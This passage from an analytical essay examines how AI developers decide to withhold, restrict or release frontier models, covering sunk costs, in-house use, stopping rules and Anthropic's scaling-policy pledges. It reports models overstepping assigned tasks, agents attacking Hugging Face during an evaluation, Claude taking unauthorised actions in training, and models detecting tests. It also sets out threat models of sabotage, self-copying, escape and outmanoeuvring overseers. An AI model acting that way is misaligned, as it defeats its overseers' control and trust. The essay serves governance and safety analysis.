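The decision also gives little idea of what OpenAI would do with a flagship that had no substitute. The closest comparison is GPT-6 Astra, which was much better than anything OpenAI was selling and had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI had released it with restrictions a few weeks earlier. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra also sometimes went beyond its assigned task in simulated systems. Origo adds that, according to OpenAI, it still respected more safety limits than GPT-5.6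 Sol.

OpenAI seems to have tolerated some overstepping in a model that was better behaved than its predecessor, and rejected a model that was worse behaved. If that was the standard, it works only as long as the older model is acceptable. It would also permit a slightly better-behaved model with far more dangerous abilities. But the two cases differ in more than the availability of a substitute, because a developer can block requests for help with hacking but can't easily block an agent's habit of ignoring its instructions.

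### Kept from the public, used in-house

A withheld model has salvage value if its developer uses it in-house, and by late 2026 this had become common for the most capable models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that more than two dozen people had described a widening gap between what the companies' models could do and what people could control.

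The unreleased models are far more capable than those on sale, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*, which summarises the Axios report. An unreleased Claude reportedly helped a mathematician to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of problems. If the proofs are right, the companies have put these models to valuable use without selling them.

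Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have also discussed whether to keep future frontier models permanently in-house, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some think the problems are solvable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. All the sources are anonymous, but neither company denied the concern. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes Anthropic's spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

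METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had made that case in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR argued that testing a product just before sale works for cars and toys because the main danger is to the customer, whereas a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves might steal its parameters, employees might misuse it, or it might pursue goals of its own, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself elsewhere.

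METR also points out that training is harder to undo than release. A company can end the risk from customers by switching off their access, but thieves can steal a model for as long as the company stores it. So METR wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, test it before staff use it widely, secure the parameters early and tell the public more. It still considers tests before release necessary.

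The evidence for this position is much stronger than it was in 2025. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a safety evaluation, before any release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, concluded that release to outsiders is no longer the important barrier, because a clever model with bad goals will do harm during training or testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes him and reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks with a new model. Some models can detect when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. A developer may therefore release a model, or use it in-house, without knowing of a reason to withhold it.

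Using a withheld model inside the company also carries risk. Suppose that in-house use is worth 5 if all goes well, but has a probability r of causing the same disaster, a loss of 40. Its value is then 5(1 − r) − 40r, or 5 − 45r. At a risk of 5%, in-house use is worth 2.75. Above about 11%, its value is negative, and the company should not use the model at all. Managers who want a return on the money they spent could easily skip this calculation. They would have kept their promise not to release the model, and outsiders would find it hard to notice the problem.

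AI Futures Notes agrees that in-house use is dangerous but concludes that delaying public release can make matters worse. The essay imagines a company using an AI model to do AI research, including building a more capable successor. If the first model has bad goals, or serves only a few people, it can pass this on to the successor. By the time anyone considers releasing the successor, it may be too late to intervene. The successor might appear safe in tests, outmanoeuvre the people trying to restrain it, or escape. Competition would also push the company to release it.

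On this view, withholding the first model from the public does nothing to prevent the dangerous step and hides it from everyone else. The public doesn't find out how capable AI has become, a few companies keep the power for themselves, and outside researchers can't use the best models to work on safety. The author thinks that sharing a model with selected partners loses most of the benefits of public release. He would rather companies publicly release models that are close to automating AI research before using them for that purpose.

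The author accepts the strongest objection to a public release, which is that rivals can use the model for their own research or train on its outputs, speeding up everyone and shrinking the leader's advantage. A release also helps people who want to build weapons or attack computer systems. The author thinks these harms are probably smaller than the benefits, at least for models at the level of Mythos, which he does not consider capable of causing a global catastrophe. He says the piece is unpolished and that he could easily change his mind.

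The dispute is partly about which disaster is more likely. Someone who mostly fears criminals and terrorists has good reason to support withholding a model that makes it easier to hack or build bioweapons, particularly for a few months while defenders prepare. Withholding it does little for someone who mostly fears the models themselves, or the companies that control them, unless the company also limits its own use. Company staff were using Mythos from February, and the public had nothing comparable until June.

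Anthropic has begun to limit its own use of new models slightly. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company now waits 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making later models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait, for 60 to 90 days according to Business Today. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic checks whether it observes the 14 days, and that the company decides what counts as safety work. Still, the rule restricts in-house use, which few earlier holds did.

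### Two predictions

If the cost of training a model makes it harder to withhold, developers would withhold more expensive models less often or for less time. If the revenue at stake matters more, the models they withhold would mostly be ones with close substitutes among their own products. Both could be true, and there is only a little evidence about either.

As the first prediction implies, the holds that ended in a general release got shorter as models became more expensive. The first Claude waited about a year, GPT-2 nine months, GPT-4 seven months and the Mythos class under four. GPT-4's training run cost about 800 times as much as reproducing GPT-2. However, rivals also got much closer over those years. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are now rarely more than a few months apart. Each month of waiting therefore uses up more of a model's useful life, so even a developer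 that ignored sunk costs would have shortened its holds.

Training costs reached their highest level in 2026, yet developers voluntarily held back or restricted at least six models that year. If high costs made withholding nearly impossible, that year should have had the fewest such cases. But the models had also become more dangerous, newspapers and governments were paying more attention, and companies were releasing more models. These changes could easily hide a mild effect of cost.

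The six cases are almost no evidence for the second prediction, although they seem to fit it better than the first. In all six, the company already had other models available, but almost every frontier model now comes from a company that has older ones. If this is true of 95% of them and substitutes make no difference to the decision, the chance that all six withheld models would have had a substitute is still 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

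OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2022, the only companies in the table with nothing else on sale, held their models back for a long time. This appears to contradict the second prediction, but neither company had many customers or a public revenue forecast to meet. A substitute matters because it reduces what the developer loses by waiting, and a developer with no established market may not lose much either. Rivals' products seem to have the opposite effect from a company's own. The holds on LaMDA and Claude both ended after ChatGPT was released, while OpenAI lost little by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra because it already had GPT-6 Astra.

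Those two versions of Astra are the closest thing to a fair test of the second prediction, since the company, the month and the rules were almost the same. OpenAI released the version that had no good substitute but not the one that did. The versions also had different types of fault and drew different amounts of public attention, so a single pair can't settle the question. The comparison can't test the first prediction, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what either version cost.

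Outsiders also have a very incomplete list of cases. They rarely learn about a model that a company quietly drops, but are much more likely to notice when a famous one is not released. Suppose that developers finish 10 flagships and 40 minor versions in a year, and withhold 2 of the flagships and 20 of the minor versions. If outsiders hear about both withheld flagships but only 3 of the withheld minor versions, they will think that developers withhold 20% of flagships and 7.5% of minor versions, when the true figure for minor versions is 50%. Secrecy could thus reverse the pattern that researchers are looking for.

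The table also lacks models that were released when they should have been held back. A developer that releases a model despite alarming test results has every reason not to mention them, and a test that lasts only a few days may not find anything alarming. These are the cases in which sunk costs would do harm. A company that released every model regardless of the results would not appear in the table at all, while Anthropic, which announces its holds, appears several times.

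The reasons companies give also call for some caution, because safety is a more flattering explanation for a delay than poor performance or a shortage of chips. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw its original timetable, so outsiders cannot check how far it slipped. The essay accepts that the timetable did slip, because a false statement in a share prospectus can have legal consequences. Jain's account of GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to believe because it is detailed and unflattering to OpenAI's own training, whereas Zuckerberg's remark about Muse has no such detail.

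A better test may already be under way. The models that the employees described in November are apparently well ahead of anything their developers sell, and the companies have presumably spent heavily on them. If a rival starts selling an equally capable model in 2027, Anthropic and OpenAI will have nothing comparable on sale unless they release theirs. If they still keep their models in-house for many months, that would be strong evidence that a developer can withhold an expensive flagship. A quick release would be harder to interpret, because the loss of customers alone could explain it. The exception would be if one company had spent far more than the other on an equally good model and released it sooner.

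## Rules and budgets set before a run begins

If managers find it harder to give up a model once they have paid for it, they should decide as much as they can before they spend the money. A developer can fix the conditions for stopping, test the model while most of the money is unspent, set cash aside for a delay, or give the final decision to somebody who did not approve the run. Management researchers have tried some of these remedies on people who kept backing failing projects, and AI developers have adopted or promised others.

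### Remedies for managers who persist

Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several remedies for escalation in a variation on Staw's 1976 experiment. Business students played managers who chose which of two products should get extra marketing money. They then learned that their product was doing badly and divided a further sum between the two. Students put less into the failing product if they had first set a minimum target and agreed to change course if they missed it. They also put in less if they expected to be judged on how carefully they decided rather than on the result, or if the experimenters had made failure seem to reflect less on them.

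A minimum target is the easiest of these to copy, but it would have to concern risk rather than sales, because a dangerous model may beat every sales forecast. Judging executives on how they decided would mean rewarding them for running the tests properly and obeying the results, not for launching on time. That would also weaken a pressure unrelated to sunk costs. A manager who personally gains from any release will, as in the drug companies, accept more risk than her company should.

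Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) studied a decision closer to the release of a model. Managers in their experiments had to decide whether to withdraw a failing new product, and many wanted to keep it on the market. Setting a stopping rule in advance reduced this commitment, as did bringing in a new decision-maker to choose whether to stop or continue.

Withdrawing a failing product is good for the company, so a newcomer needed only to see the figures clearly to make the right decision. When a risky model has eager customers, a newcomer who sees clearly will see the potential revenue as well as the danger. She may be less attached to the training run than the person who approved it, but she faces the same pressure from rivals and investors.

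Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) studied the effect of a new decision-maker outside the laboratory by following 132 California banks over nine years. Turnover among senior managers predicted larger provisions for loan losses and more write-offs of bad loans. New managers also have a selfish reason to write off loans quickly, since their predecessors get the blame and later results look better, so the study can't prove that the old managers had been unable to accept their losses. Guenzel's takeover study, in which the effect of an accidental overpayment shrank after the chief executive left, has less of this problem.

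Handing the decision to someone else probably removes the urge to defend one's own choice, but not the dislike of waste. Arkes and Blumer's students showed that dislike even when they were only giving an opinion.

### Stopping at a fifth of the budget

A stopping rule costs much less to obey early in a run than at the end. Return to the developer that pays 4 for a run, gains 10 from a safe release, loses 40 in a disaster and has no other use for the model. As before, the finished model will carry a disaster risk of either 2%, which makes release worth 9, or 30%, which makes it worth −5. A developer that would withhold the riskier model should carry on with the run only while

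p × 9 > cost still to pay

where p is the chance that the model turns out to be the safer kind.

| Share of budget spent | Cost still to pay | Lowest p at which to carry on |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 44% |
| 20% | 3.2 | 36% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 22% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 4% |

The standard for continuing a run falls as the money is spent, and it should, because finishing costs less. A developer that stops at 20% has lost 0.8 and can spend the other 3.2 on something else, such as a run with different training data, and its managers can point to that saving. A developer that withholds the finished model has lost 4 and saves nothing, and by then it may have a sales team and a launch date. By the prospect theory formula used earlier, a loss of 0.8 hurts about a quarter as much as a loss of 4.

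Early tests are most valuable to a developer that can't trust itself to withhold a dangerous model once training is finished. With even odds of a safe or a dangerous model, the developer that would withhold the dangerous one gained 0.5 on average, and the one that would release it anyway lost 2. If a test at 20% of the budget identifies the dangerous kind and both developers stop when it does, each gains 2.1 on average. If the test misses one dangerous model in five, the developer that would release it still gains 1.3 on average.

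This assumes that people who could not shelve a finished model could still abandon one that is a fifth complete. The near-completion experiments support this assumption, since people were more willing to continue projects that were almost done.

The evidence at 20% is also weaker. Anthropic (2023) warned in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that a partly trained model may lack abilities that later fine-tuning will bring out. A test partway through pre-training could well have missed GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, which probably came from training it to work more independently.

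The spacing of tests also matters. Anthropic planned to test whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold, a measure that counts improvements in method as extra computation. If a new run used 16 times the effective compute of the last model tested, with no change in method, Anthropic would test it a quarter of the way through and again at the end, spending three-quarters of the money between the two tests. If the run used only four times as much, the first test would come after all the money had been spent.

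Anthropic had planned for this by setting its alarms to go off well before a model became dangerous, with a margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute. The margin makes an overshoot less harmful, but the company would still have paid for the whole run by the time the alarm went off.

### Measures for a training run

Developers and researchers have suggested various rules for the period before a release, most of which address only one kind of pressure.

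| Measure | Effect on the pull of sunk costs | Effect on forward-looking pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before the run | acts before there is any | slight, since the cost of the run still counts against going ahead |
| Tests during the run | weakens it | slight, for the same reason |
| Compute threshold | none by itself | none by itself |
| Safety case before a run continues | weakens it | none, unless rivals must do the same |
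| No promised release dates, other work ready for the chips | none | weakens it |
| New decision-maker | weakens it | none, if she answers to the same owners |
| Cash reserve for a pause | none | weakens the fear of running out of money |
| Public promise to pause | none directly | adds a loss of reputation on the other side |

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, recommended that before a run begins, developers test weaker models from earlier runs or small experiments and use the results to forecast what the run would produce. They would then test the new model at regular intervals during training. If the results were worrying enough, they would delay or pause the run, find out why the problem had appeared, and change the data, the training tasks or the design. They could also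 train a smaller model.

The same paper also advises developers to expect interruptions, to have other useful projects ready for the idle chips, and to avoid firm promises to customers or investors about when a particular model will come out. Having other work for the chips matters because a developer whose chips would stand idle gives up more by withholding a model. Promises are harder to avoid for a company with public shareholders. Anthropic's statements to its investors about frequent, overlapping releases are close to a promise, even without a date.

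Governments have used the amount of computation in a training run as a warning sign because they don't have to wait for the model to exist. Heim and Koessler observed in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that a developer can estimate this figure before training and that outsiders, such as the company renting out the chips, can check it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.

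Runs that use more computation also tend to cost more, so a threshold picks out the runs that would be hardest to write off. But Heim and Koessler wanted it only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, not for determining what safeguards they need. A frontier run in 2026 almost certainly passes the European threshold, so a developer can't use it to decide which runs to stop.

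Heim and Koessler also advised counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually needed only about 1% as much computation. Developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, so a threshold that excluded it would not account for some of the spending and risk.

OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that a safety case should come before a frontier run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Under this rule, an ambiguous test result stops the run, whereas an ordinary stopping rule lets it continue unless somebody finds enough evidence of danger. This should help counter managers who interpret ambiguous results favorably because they have already spent money on the run. However, the people who write the case will often want the run to continue, so somebody else needs to judge it.

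### Holds on training

Developers held back training for short periods in 2026. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post, *Path to Astra*.

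OpenAI put the run on hold before spending any training money on it, so the decision is weak evidence of how the company would treat a finished model. It may already have paid for a base model that the run was going to improve, but it would keep that model however long it waited. The main drawbacks of waiting were the delay and any chips left idle.

Anthropic also slowed some of its training after its models took unauthorised actions. It told Axios that it had paused work in certain training environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed-off computer systems in which models train. In November, Business Today reported a six-week delay to the training of Anthropic's next model. These pauses had practical aims that a company could expect to meet within weeks. None of the known holds was an open-ended stop, which would be needed if a test showed a model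 to be dangerous for reasons nobody understood.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic has the longest public record of a stopping rule. Its first policy, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they were, with stricter precautions at each level. The company committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models were about to need stricter precautions than it had in place, and said in the announcement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement responding to the British government's support for such policies, called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

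Under Anthropic's early rules, if tests showed that a finished model had passed the next level during training, the company would lock down access to its parameters and its leaders would consider deleting them. The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) was firmer. If the company could not store a model securely enough even with temporary measures, it would delete the parameters, though it expected this to be rare. This rule strongly opposes the sunk-cost effect, since it requires the company to give up even the model's salvage value.

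Both versions had exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the 2024 version widened the exception, making the pledge depend on what other companies did. If any rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk.

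Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the promise to pause on its own or the rule about deleting parameters. The company says that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

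In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model able to speed up AI research dramatically, and has clear evidence that no rival is close behind. The second is when every rival with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic does not yet match. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

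Anthropic's stated reasons for the change all concern rivals and the future. That doesn't prove past spending had no influence, since a company would be unlikely to admit it, and the timing invites suspicion. According to AI Futures Notes, staff began using Claude Mythos on the day the new policy took effect, so Anthropic dropped the pledge when it had just finished its most capable model. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. He also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

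In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) argue that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. While the pledge stood, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have brought scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They think a report in which Anthropic concludes that the risk is too high, but explains why it is going ahead, won't provoke the same reaction. A pause would also have been a believable signal to everyone else. They worry that other companies, many of which copied Anthropic's policy, will now weaken their own.

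They defend dropping the pledge by arguing that Anthropic probably wouldn't have paused. If the company had kept the pledge, it could have fallen behind or used the exception. Using the exception would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. They thought dropping the pledge openly was better than either. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a danger threshold, because doing so would bring expensive precautions or a pause.

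A serious weakness of stopping rules in general is that the stricter the consequence, the more the people reading the test results want to find that the model has passed. If a pause would be costly and a result could honestly be read either way, they can avoid the pause by reading the result generously, without breaking the rule. Simonson and Staw's minimum targets avoided this problem because a sales figure is either above the target or below it, whereas judgements about dangerous abilities are rarely so clear.

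In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi presents the view that Anthropic was right to give up the pledge but that people should hold a company accountable for breaking its promises. If a company loses nothing by breaking one promise, its next will be less credible. Nozick's argument about principles supports the same conclusion, since someone who has made one exception has less to lose by making another.

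Anthropic's behaviour after February complicates the criticism. Even without the pledge, it restricted Mythos, paused some training environments and held back newer models. Those decisions may have been easier because the company could choose how long each measure would last.

### Paying for a pause

Only the first version of the policy, from 2023, included a financial commitment. Anthropic undertook to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training or "an extended delay between training and deployment" of more advanced models. Partners would keep their access to existing models in the meantime. This was the only provision aimed directly at the financial pressures that remain even when nobody cares about sunk costs.

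The commitment is missing from the 2024 version, and Anthropic did not mention the removal in the list of changes it published with that version. In its place, the company said it would rehearse a pause in training and warn staff that one might happen. Warning staff is sensible, because a pause they expect may feel less like a failure, but it does not help the company afford one. Version 3.0 does not cover the finances of a pause either, and none of the later changes that Anthropic lists, up to July 2026, restores the commitment.

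Anthropic could probably afford a pause anyway. Even if its compute bill doubled to about $20 billion a quarter, the cash and short-term investments it held in June would cover more than six quarters of compute with no revenue, not counting the money from its share sale. It dropped the pledge because of falling behind, which a cash reserve would not prevent. The missing commitment matters more as an example to smaller developers, which copied other parts of the policy and could run out of money during a delay.

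Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. This spending would shorten a pause rather than fund one, because more of the safeguards would be ready when a dangerous model appeared. That benefit would not depend on what rivals did.

The company could also change who applies the rule. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether the safety arguments are strong enough to go ahead. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy, only when the case rests largely on what rivals are doing. A chief executive who approved an expensive run therefore has a large say in whether to use the resulting model. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to ask for an outside review, but the reviewers can only comment.

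The most promising decision-maker would be someone outside the company who also had power over its rivals. Shevlane and colleagues imagined auditors or regulators who could refuse permission for a risky run. A regulator would have no training costs of its own to recover, and if it held every developer to the same standard, complying would not put a company behind its rivals.
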